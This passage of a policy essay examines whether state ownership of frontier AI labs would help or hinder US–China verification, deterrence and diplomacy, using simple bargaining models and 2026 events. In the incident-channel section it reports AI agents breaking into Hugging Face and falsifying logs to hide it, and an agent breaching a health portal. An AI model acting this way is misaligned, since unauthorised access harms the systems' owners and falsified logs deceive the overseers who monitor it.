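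The inspectors would still have to confirm that the declared work was allowed. Baker and colleagues suggest small computer clusters that both sides could guard, where trusted machines would analyse sensitive data and report only whether the owner had complied. They also describe sensors that could show whether the chips had done more computing than the owner admitted. Both the clusters and the sensors could work with existing chips, but engineers would first need to build them, make them tamper-proof and let hostile experts try to fool them.

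Security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence. Some are already common because customers want to protect their data. But each government would worry that the other government or the manufacturer had hidden a back door in the design. Baker and colleagues expect that states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. If these tools worked perfectly, state ownership would matter much less. In the earlier example, equipment that raised what Washington could bear at the weapons site from 0.2 to 0.5 would make a deal possible again. Vaynman and Volpe think effective checks would require disclosures no military could accept. They are probably right about current tools, but Harack's argument is about tools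 that engineers could still build.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describing that work, noted that a verification scheme suitable for road-traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Companies have trade secrets like that formula, and a state laboratory could have state secrets as well. China might use a stolen training method in a commercial product, but it could use details of an American cyberweapon to defend itself or to attack.

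A complete halt is much easier to check than a limit on what a data centre may do. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting off the power as the fallback when other methods leave too much doubt. Inspectors don't need to read any code to confirm that a building is drawing almost no electricity. A classified laboratory with no outside customers might accept a shutdown more readily than a company that would lose its income. State ownership could therefore help a treaty that halted frontier training, even if it hindered one that allowed some work and banned the rest. Inspectors would still have to find any secret sites.

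### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance with little preparation. Classification would weaken these checks more than any others.

Suppose that 200 people would have to know about a banned training run, and that each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

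1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If security vetting and the threat of prison cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the result is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Employees influence one another, so a loyal team might keep quiet together, and one resignation might prompt several more. A company can also frighten its staff into silence with lawsuits or the loss of valuable shares. But they can usually find another job in the industry, and many know people at rival firms. The national project Aschenbrenner describes would limit researchers' freedom to leave.

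A treaty could require both governments to let laboratory staff speak privately to inspectors, and to exempt those conversations from secrecy laws. Baker and colleagues envisage narrow, non-public reporting of this kind, along with measures to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. American officials might accept such conversations at a civilian laboratory. Both governments would probably be more reluctant to let weapons designers meet a rival's inspectors alone.

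### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

International inspectors check chemical factories even when they are privately owned. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, companies declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit a selection of them. For one class of plant, inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. They look for signs of banned production, and managers can take steps to protect trade secrets.

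The American chemical industry helped to design these inspections and tested them at its own plants. It also had a financial motive, because American companies stood to lose $600 million a year if their country stayed outside the convention's regulated markets, according to Vaynman and Volpe's chapter. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy was fairly mild, since a pesticide maker's secrets are worth a lot to its competitors but usually little to a foreign army.

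The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers government sites. Inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared chemical weapons, which shows that a state can open even its arsenals when it wants to prove that it is disarming. Verifying that states had declared everything was harder. Syria left parts of its programme out of its declaration when it joined in 2013. In March 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a Soviet-developed nerve agent in Salisbury, less than six months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. These cases don't prove that state ownership caused the concealment, because few private companies have any reason to make nerve agents.

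The Soviet Union's germ weapons programme went much further. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no provision for routine inspections. By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products while secretly developing diseases as weapons. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

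British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991 and found equipment that their hosts could not convincingly explain. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another, with visits to military sites to follow. Russia let visitors into some former Biopreparat laboratories but kept them out of its military ones, and the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s.

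All those laboratories belonged to the state, so ownership cannot explain why Russia opened some and closed others. Military control is a better explanation, which fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. Because the Soviet state owned almost the whole economy, the case cannot show that a private programme would have been easier to catch. It does show that a civilian label proves little. It also suggests that a state programme with tens of thousands of workers can stay hidden for more than a decade before an insider reveals its scale. The parties to an AI treaty might need to detect a violation within weeks.

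American drug companies, by contrast, lobbied against routine visits when diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001. They feared that inspectors would steal production methods or valuable strains of microbes, and that a visit might start rumours about weapons work. Russian experts had already inspected Pfizer sites in 1994 under the 1992 agreement.

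The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001, citing risks to national security and confidential business information. It also doubted that the inspections would detect cheating. That September, the New York Times revealed that the government had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Companies had lobbied hard, but the government also had its own reasons to keep inspectors out.

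AI developers may resemble drug companies more than chemical ones, because a thief can grow more of a stolen microbe and can run copied model weights on any suitable hardware. Both industries were privately owned, yet the chemical companies helped write inspection rules while the drug companies fought them. The secrets at stake and the consequences of staying out seem to have mattered more than who owned the companies.

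The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allows a closer comparison between state and private owners. American inspectors watched the gates of a state-owned missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. Both teams could check for banned missiles leaving each site without studying how the factory made the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman use the treaty as an example of the trade-off between transparency and security becoming mild enough to allow inspections. Both owners accepted much the same arrangement, though this is only one pair of factories, and each government had a strong reason to insist on equal treatment.

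Data centres have no single gate where inspectors could check for a banned model leaving. The closest equivalent would be a recorder on the network cables, but a thief could still carry a model out on a disk. Inspectors would also have to know where all the cables were, and a state that ran both the laboratory and the telephone network would find it easier to lay one in secret.

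## Would the expected shift in power be large enough to provoke an attack?

If inspections could not reassure China's leaders about a guarded American laboratory, they would have to choose between attacking it and living with the risk. States usually accept falling behind a rival. Britain, for example, did not go to war to stop the American economy from overtaking its own in the late nineteenth century. A preventive attack makes sense only for a state that expects to lose a great deal by waiting and thinks it can still win now with losses it can bear.

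Fearon's 1995 article set out this reasoning. In 2006, the political scientist Robert Powell extended it by showing that large, rapid shifts in power could be the common cause of several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. A simple version of the argument uses two periods and basic arithmetic.

### When waiting costs more than fighting

Two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The prize could be influence in East Asia, or the gains from a new technology. One of the states expects to become weaker and is thinking of attacking now. An attack would succeed with probability p, and the winner would keep the prize in both years. Fighting costs the attacker c whether it wins or loses, so an attack is worth

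2p − c

If the declining state waits, its rival can try to buy peace by giving up the whole of this year's prize. But the rival can't make a binding promise about next year, when the declining state's chance of winning a war will have fallen by d. Next year the declining state will therefore get only what it could gain by fighting then, or nothing if fighting would cost more than it gained. Waiting is worth at most

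1 + max(0, p − d − c)

The table shows four cases in which an attack now has a 70% chance of success.

| Case | c | d | Value of attacking | Most that waiting can yield | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack, small shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Cheap attack, large shift | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Attack |
| Costly attack | 0.5 | Any | 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.2 | Wait |
| Costly attack, and a loss of 0.3 next year that the state cannot resist | 0.5 | Any | 0.9 | 0.7 | Attack |

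In the second case, the rival could hand over everything it has this year and still not prevent the war. In the last case, the declining state expects to miss out on the prize next year and also to lose something it already has, such as control over its own government, to the stronger rival.

Without that extra loss, a state with a 70% chance of success gains by attacking only if d is above 0.3 and c is below 0.4. In general, d must exceed 1 − p and c must be below 2p − 1. A state with less than an even chance of success therefore never gains by attacking, however fast it is declining. China might well be in that position. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that it could hit hundreds of American AI sites without nuclear weapons.

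Fear of a loss that a government could not resist can override this. The numbers in the last case could represent small chances of enormous disasters. If nuclear war and foreign domination each counted as a loss of 10, a c of 0.5 would represent a 5% chance of nuclear war, and a loss of 0.3 would represent a 3% chance of domination. The government would attack even though attacking was more likely than waiting to end in disaster, because it would also expect to win more of the prize. If the attack's chance of success were only 50%, the government would wait.

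The model also assumes that a successful attack settles matters for good, whereas wrecking a data centre may only delay the rival. Take the second case again, and assume that success buys one year, after which the attacker has to bargain from the strength it has today. The attack is then worth

0.7 − 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 1.05

which is slightly less than the 1.1 from waiting. An attacker that could only buy time would need a cheaper attack, a better chance of success or a more frightening future.

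### Which side would be more likely to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines much the same quantities without the algebra. Its framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. Three of them are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive strategy would work and what it would cost, which correspond roughly to d, p and c. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. That includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, which is the irresistible loss in the table.

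The study applies the framework to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND's version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

The model suggests why a country with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than one trying to prevent that monopoly. The monopolist might have a 90% chance of winning a war at a cost of 0.2, and expect that chance to fall to 50% once its rival caught up. Attacking would then be worth 1.6 to it, and waiting at most 1.3. A country trying to prevent the monopoly would have to attack without AGI, based on a guess about its rival's progress. If it had a 40% chance of winning at a cost of 0.5, attacking would be worth only 0.3.

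An article in Lawfare also suggests that a country with the only AGI might be tempted to conquer its rivals before they had AGI too. It could use the AGI to design weapons, fly millions of combat drones and attack its enemies' computers.

This finding complicates the case for Washington owning the leading laboratory, because it implies that the United States would be the more likely attacker if the project succeeds. A company with an AGI monopoly would still need a government to go to war on its behalf, whereas a president whose government owned the laboratory would already command both the AI and the armed forces.

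Burdette and Demelash think the risk of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country to get there. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because countries that are behind have time to catch up.

Root is more pessimistic about how the two governments would treat each other. In the simplest version of his game, the economy grows fastest if both cooperate, but each government does better by sabotaging its rival, whether or not the rival cooperates. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. His result is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, since governments often sabotage rivals they would not go to war with.

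### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon doubts that AI could leave a nuclear power facing a loss it could not resist. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a country with superintelligence would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack unless it had either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads and destroy them almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Even if AI raised the chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers to 99%, the chance of destroying them all would be

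0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. But this treats each launcher as a separate gamble. A cyberattack that silenced the enemy's whole command system would be one gamble, possibly with better odds.

Fearon thinks a government could guard against a cyberattack on its nuclear systems by isolating them more strictly from other networks. A failure of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy recovered. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise identifies no reliable way for an AGI to get into computers that have no outside connection. People can carry malicious software into such computers, as they probably did when Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges. But damaging one factory's machines is much easier than disabling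 every Chinese submarine and missile unit at once.

Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. An enemy could add decoys or build hypersonic missiles that change direction unpredictably. Even if the defences stopped every missile, the enemy could still send nuclear weapons by undersea drone or smuggle them in beforehand. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

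He compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win an auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Washington has failed to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. China has a far larger economy and arsenal, so it could presumably refuse American demands on anything it considered vital.

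If Fearon is right, attacking the United States would do China great harm, and China would have much less to fear from waiting. This is a strong argument against the beliefs behind the Manhattan trap. It is less reassuring about disputes that don't threaten national survival, because Fearon accepts that early users of AI might gain or hold marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

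Beijing cares far more about Taiwan than most countries care about marginal territory. If it expected American AI to put the island permanently out of reach, it might bring forward an invasion rather than attack the laboratories in California. State ownership would make an early invasion more likely if it got AI into the American armed forces sooner, and less likely if the government kept the project civilian and Beijing believed it would stay that way.

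Fearon also warns that a government worried about its nuclear deterrent would build new weapons to restore it. That could itself be dangerous because, in a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to fire first, even if neither had planned to.

### Leaders act on what they expect

Chinese leaders might not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI will do than on what it can do. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent would be effective for only six more months would feel the same pressure to attack whether or not it was right.

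RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will be like might make the pressure to attack especially strong. But the same uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking large risks over a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

Mueller sees two reasons why Beijing might not want to attack. It might be happy to let American companies get to AGI first, then copy their methods and put the technology to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that a private laboratory had built.

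A state-owned American project would weaken both reasons. Better security would make copying harder, and Chinese leaders would no longer doubt that the government could use what the laboratory built. Some people in Beijing, such as the military researchers Xiao studied, already have little doubt about this, but senior leaders have probably noticed that Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate how much military power AGI will bring. He admits that the US government has limited influence over expectations about AGI, because companies looking for investors have good reasons to encourage them. If the government bought the companies, it could tell their managers to make more modest claims. But a president asking Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars would also need to make a persuasive case, and would probably talk about beating China.

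### Why Washington left China's first bomb alone

The United States faced a similar decision in 1963 and 1964, as China prepared to test its first nuclear weapon. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified papers. In July 1963, President Kennedy was worried enough to have Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on whether he would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

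American officials then studied air strikes and covert sabotage, including operations by teams from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, argued that the danger did not justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. He did not expect a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power in Asia much. An attack would probably only delay the programme, and the United States might not have found all the important sites.

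On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking China's nuclear sites if the two countries began fighting for some other reason. China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

The doubts about intelligence turned out to be justified. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium enriched at a plant they thought was not yet producing enough for a bomb. An attack on the suspected plutonium site might have started a war without stopping the test.

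In the model's terms, officials expected a small d, did not trust their estimate of p and feared that c might include a wider war in Asia. The Chinese programme was entirely state-owned and existed to build weapons, but that was not enough to provoke an attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

AI might shift power much more than China's first few bombs did, so leaders might decide differently today. But an attacker would now face a nuclear-armed rival, which should make leaders more cautious. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It thought its survival might be at stake, each country had one main target, and neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States or China might also fear for its survival, but its rival's AI industry has no single main target, and the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

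### What a seven-month lead would mean

The American lead in AI does not yet look decisive. Finke, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson, puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. How dangerous this lead looks depends on how fast AI improves. If a measure of ability doubled every year, a seven-month lead would make the best American system about 1.5 times as capable as the best Chinese one. If it doubled every month, the American system would be 128 times as capable.

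The speed at which armed forces can use a new system matters too. In the second case in the table, the declining state's chance of winning fell by 0.5. Assume that American AI would have this effect on China if the US armed forces had fully adopted it and China's had not begun. If adoption takes each country three years at a steady pace, and China starts seven months later, the United States will never be more than 7/36 of the way ahead. The largest fall in China's chance of winning would be

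0.5 × 7/36 ≈ 0.10

This is the first case in the table, where waiting is better. If adoption took less than seven months, the United States would finish before China started, and China would face the full fall of 0.5.

A national project could lengthen the US lead, which Aschenbrenner wants to be perhaps two years. If adoption takes three years, a two-year lead would reduce China's chance of winning by 0.5 × 24/36, or about 0.33. That is just above the 0.3 at which, in the example, an attack that would do China little harm becomes worthwhile. So a project that achieved the lead its supporters want could make an attack rational when it had not been before.

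These figures are only illustrative, and slower adoption would make the shift smaller. Mueller assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. If adoption took six years, even a two-year lead would reduce China's chance of winning by only about 0.17.

Gradual change is much less reassuring when the lead is permanent. With ten annual prizes to divide instead of two, a state that weakened this year would do worse in all nine remaining years. If its chance of winning started at 70%, waiting a year would be better than attacking only if that chance fell by less than 0.3 ÷ 9, or about 3 percentage points. A temporary gap is easier to tolerate because the state that is behind can expect to recover. Burdette and Demelash therefore have good reason to emphasise durable advantages as well as rapid ones.

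Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, also sees danger in a slow approach to AGI. She thinks governments are most likely to misjudge each other during the long period when neither side knows how capable the other's systems are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her case for openness is better than her case for speed, because a fast race would give the country that is behind less time to adjust its defences.

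State ownership could make it harder for China to judge how far behind it is. Outsiders estimate the gap largely from models they can test. If the American government stopped selling its best models, Chinese analysts might put the American lead anywhere between two months and three years. Vaynman and Volpe expect this kind of uncertainty to discourage dramatic action, since even the leading state would not know how large its advantage was or how long it would last. But a government that feared the worst could also find no evidence to disprove its fears.

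### Drones over Amazon's data centres

Private ownership did not protect Amazon's data centres from military attack during the war between Iran and the United States in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to the company's account in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes all three as hit and reports that banking and payment services failed.

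Amazon divides its cloud regions into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails, but the Iranian drone attack knocked out two of the three zones in its Emirati region. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the US military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that American forces do use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, though they did not disclose whether the attacks affected their operations.

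Iran's stated reason for the attack was therefore what the site did, not who owned it. The laws of war similarly allow an army to attack a privately owned building if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Iran may also have chosen the data centres because they were large, fragile and within range. Government ownership would not necessarily have protected them, since Iran had fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar the previous year.

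Both sides were already fighting when the drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, which mainly served ordinary customers. Beijing would take a far greater risk by starting a war with a strike on a laboratory on American soil. But once a war over Taiwan had begun, private ownership would give Chinese commanders little reason to spare a data centre.

### How ownership would change the calculation

State ownership could move each of the quantities in the model in either direction.

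| Quantity | How ownership could encourage an attack | How ownership could discourage an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | Merged laboratories leave fewer sites to hit | The state orders backups and defences that companies would not pay for |
| Cost (c) | A remote government site has few foreign customers, so a strike angers fewer countries | A strike on government property is more likely to bring military retaliation |
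| Shift in power (d) | Pooled chips, secrecy and quick military use lengthen the lead | Bureaucracy slows the project, or the owner limits training |
| Feared loss | The government that could make demands already commands the AI | The owner gives its rival some control over how it uses the AI |

The order of the changes could matter more than their eventual size. A president might announce, for example, that the national project will move into fortified bunkers in two years. If China's chance of stopping the project is 0.7 today and will be 0.3 once the bunkers open, d is 0.4. With an attack cost of 0.1, attacking now is worth 1.3 to China and waiting is worth at most 1.2. Once the bunkers are finished, an attack will be worth only 0.5 and China will have no reason to try. The fortifications would eventually make the United States safer, but they would give China a reason to attack during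 construction.

Washington could reduce this danger by fortifying the sites before the AI inside them alarmed anyone, or by moving laboratories one at a time. Private companies that improved their security would cause the same problem, but probably more slowly and with less public talk of national power, so Beijing would be less likely to think it had limited time to attack.

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance, such as the promises and guarantees that Patell and Guest examine. Protection lowers p, threats raise c, and reassurance makes waiting look better. Each has drawbacks. A government pays for most protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the government left unprotected. Threats work better against an obvious attack, such as a missile strike, than against a cyberattack that nobody can trace.

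Some attacks may also be hard to deter, even if they are likely to fail. In the two-period model, a state that attacks and loses gives up the prize, as it might after a war. But a state that fails to corrupt a training run might lose only some hackers' time, so even a 5% chance of success could make the attempt worthwhile. State ownership might make China more cautious about such an attack if it expected Washington to treat a government laboratory as a military site. Washington could threaten to treat private laboratories the same way, but China might be less likely to believe it.

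Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy takes its name from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. If the American AI industry could lose several data centres and keep working, p would be lower and China would have less to gain from an attack.

A US plan to counter China's new AI-enabled weapons would reduce the shift in power that Washington would fear if China moved ahead, so it would be under less pressure to attack. The plan needs no agreement with Beijing, but it would do little to reduce the risk that a laboratory in either country might build a system it could not control.

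Companies may resist paying for spare capacity they don't expect to use. Mueller thinks a powerful private sector could refuse to give up efficiency unless the government convinced it of the need. A state owner could order the work, though Congress could also subsidise it or require it by law.

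## What US–China talks have achieved while companies own the technology

American and Chinese officials have been discussing AI since 2024, and private companies have built nearly all the frontier systems in that time. The talks have achieved a little: a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a planned channel for warning each other about accidents, and a spoken understanding about military AI. These results show that governments can bargain over AI without owning it.

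### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

Six months later President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, and it is probably still their clearest shared commitment on AI. It is weak evidence that state ownership makes agreement easier, even though it concerned weapons that the two states already owned. Neither leader is known to have wanted a computer to make that decision, so they gave up little by making the promise, and it included no way to check compliance.

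At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build what Chinese officials call a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". China's foreign ministry has since presented AI talks as part of that effort, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

The AI talks became more concrete in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents. After the two presidents met on 24 September, the White House announced the channel and a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement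 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

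Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the AI talks, were there. But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of those talks would be a separate meeting on 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, who attended or what followed.

### Two accounts of what was agreed

The White House and Beijing have described the same talks differently.

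| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Beijing respects the American term but still says "artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue | A new body to exchange views on risks and benefits | A continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with joint efforts to prevent misuse |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Missing from the official account of the leaders' September talks |
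| Human control | No major military action without a human involved | AI must always remain under human control; no mention of armed forces |
| Global rules | Dialogue must not drift towards global governance | The United Nations should have a central role |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on the American position on the dialogue. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

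The disagreement over the name looks mostly diplomatic. In *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (赵, 2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, which is less than agreeing to use it. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump talks about "super intelligence" and Xi about "artificial intelligence". The name could cause trouble if officials used it to decide what to report, because a model far short of superintelligence can still break into a hospital's computers.

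The difference over military AI is more serious. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said that they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

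If an AI system proposes 500 targets and an officer has ten minutes to approve the list, he can spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A human is involved, but the system has made nearly all the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make.

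Private ownership does not explain why the understanding is vague. Both armed forces belong to their states, and no company could have stopped the presidents from defining a "major military action" or publishing what they had agreed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### How an incident notice might travel

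The incident channel depends more on companies. Suppose an American developer is testing an agent, an AI system that can carry out a series of tasks on its own, and it breaks into a hospital's booking system in Guangzhou. Washington would want to tell Beijing that this was an accident before Chinese officials conclude it was an attack. Something similar has already happened between friendly countries. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

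Before Washington can explain a break-in by a US company's AI agents, the company has to discover that its agents were responsible. On 11–13 July, nearly 700 OpenAI-based agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. If the target had been in Guangzhou and the timing the same, China would have known about the attack four days before Washington could explain it. A state laboratory with equally poor monitoring would take just as long to identify its agents.

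The company then has to tell the US government, but private ownership could prevent this. The company's lawyers might worry that a report would help prosecutors or the hospital's lawyers, and its managers might want to finish their investigation first. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

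A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is much too long for a warning meant to prevent retaliation, and the Guangzhou break-in might not meet the law's definition of an incident. Congress could require companies to tell a federal office within hours of discovering that an agent had entered a foreign system. It could also bar plaintiffs from using the report in court, as it did in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

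Officials would next decide whether the incident was serious enough to tell China about. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would notify Beijing as soon as it learned of the break-in under Triolo's threshold, but might wait until the booking system failed under Chan's. The lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but a warning sent after patients had suffered would be much less convincing.

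Washington might also prefer to say nothing. Suppose a notice would cost it 2 in embarrassment and lost secrets, while China's discovering a cover-up would cost it 10. It should send the notice if the chance of discovery is above

2/10 = 20%

If the government owned the laboratory, it would be admitting to a break-in by its own system. The cost of a notice might then rise to 6 and the cost of an exposed cover-up to 15, so it would send the notice only if the chance of discovery was above

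6/15 = 40%

A state owner could get the facts sooner and still be more reluctant to share them.

Finally, someone in Beijing has to receive the warning and believe it. Public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline can also fail because one side refuses to use it, even when government ministries run both ends. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

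A reporting law would probably remove most of the delay that private ownership causes. It would help less with an agent that a customer built from a downloaded model, because the developer might never learn what the agent had done. State ownership of the developer would not solve that problem either. China would need similar rules for its own companies, and its existing controls over them might make those rules easier to introduce.

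### Why the results are modest

Washington can bargain with Beijing over soybeans without owning American soybean farms because it controls tariffs and import rules. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi agreed to create in May began work in late September. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting and its subjects the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). By contrast, when a reporter asked in October when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

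The trade talks have been slow too. The two governments proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction but had not completed them by the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reported that the decision appeared to be on hold until Trump and Xi next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Slow progress is therefore normal between these governments, even on subjects they understand much better than AI.

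A lack of political will better explains why there are no binding limits. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He also called for care with the technology, and his comments to NBC suggest he would accept some limits. But a president who does not want to slow American AI would not slow a state laboratory either. China's enthusiasm for cooperation is harder to judge, because limits at the frontier would currently restrict American companies more than Chinese ones.

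Distrust makes even small steps harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An incident report that revealed how an American model worked, or which Chinese systems it could enter, would be especially sensitive during such a dispute. Triolo thinks the channel could still be useful when tensions are high, but only if both sides can protect the information they share.

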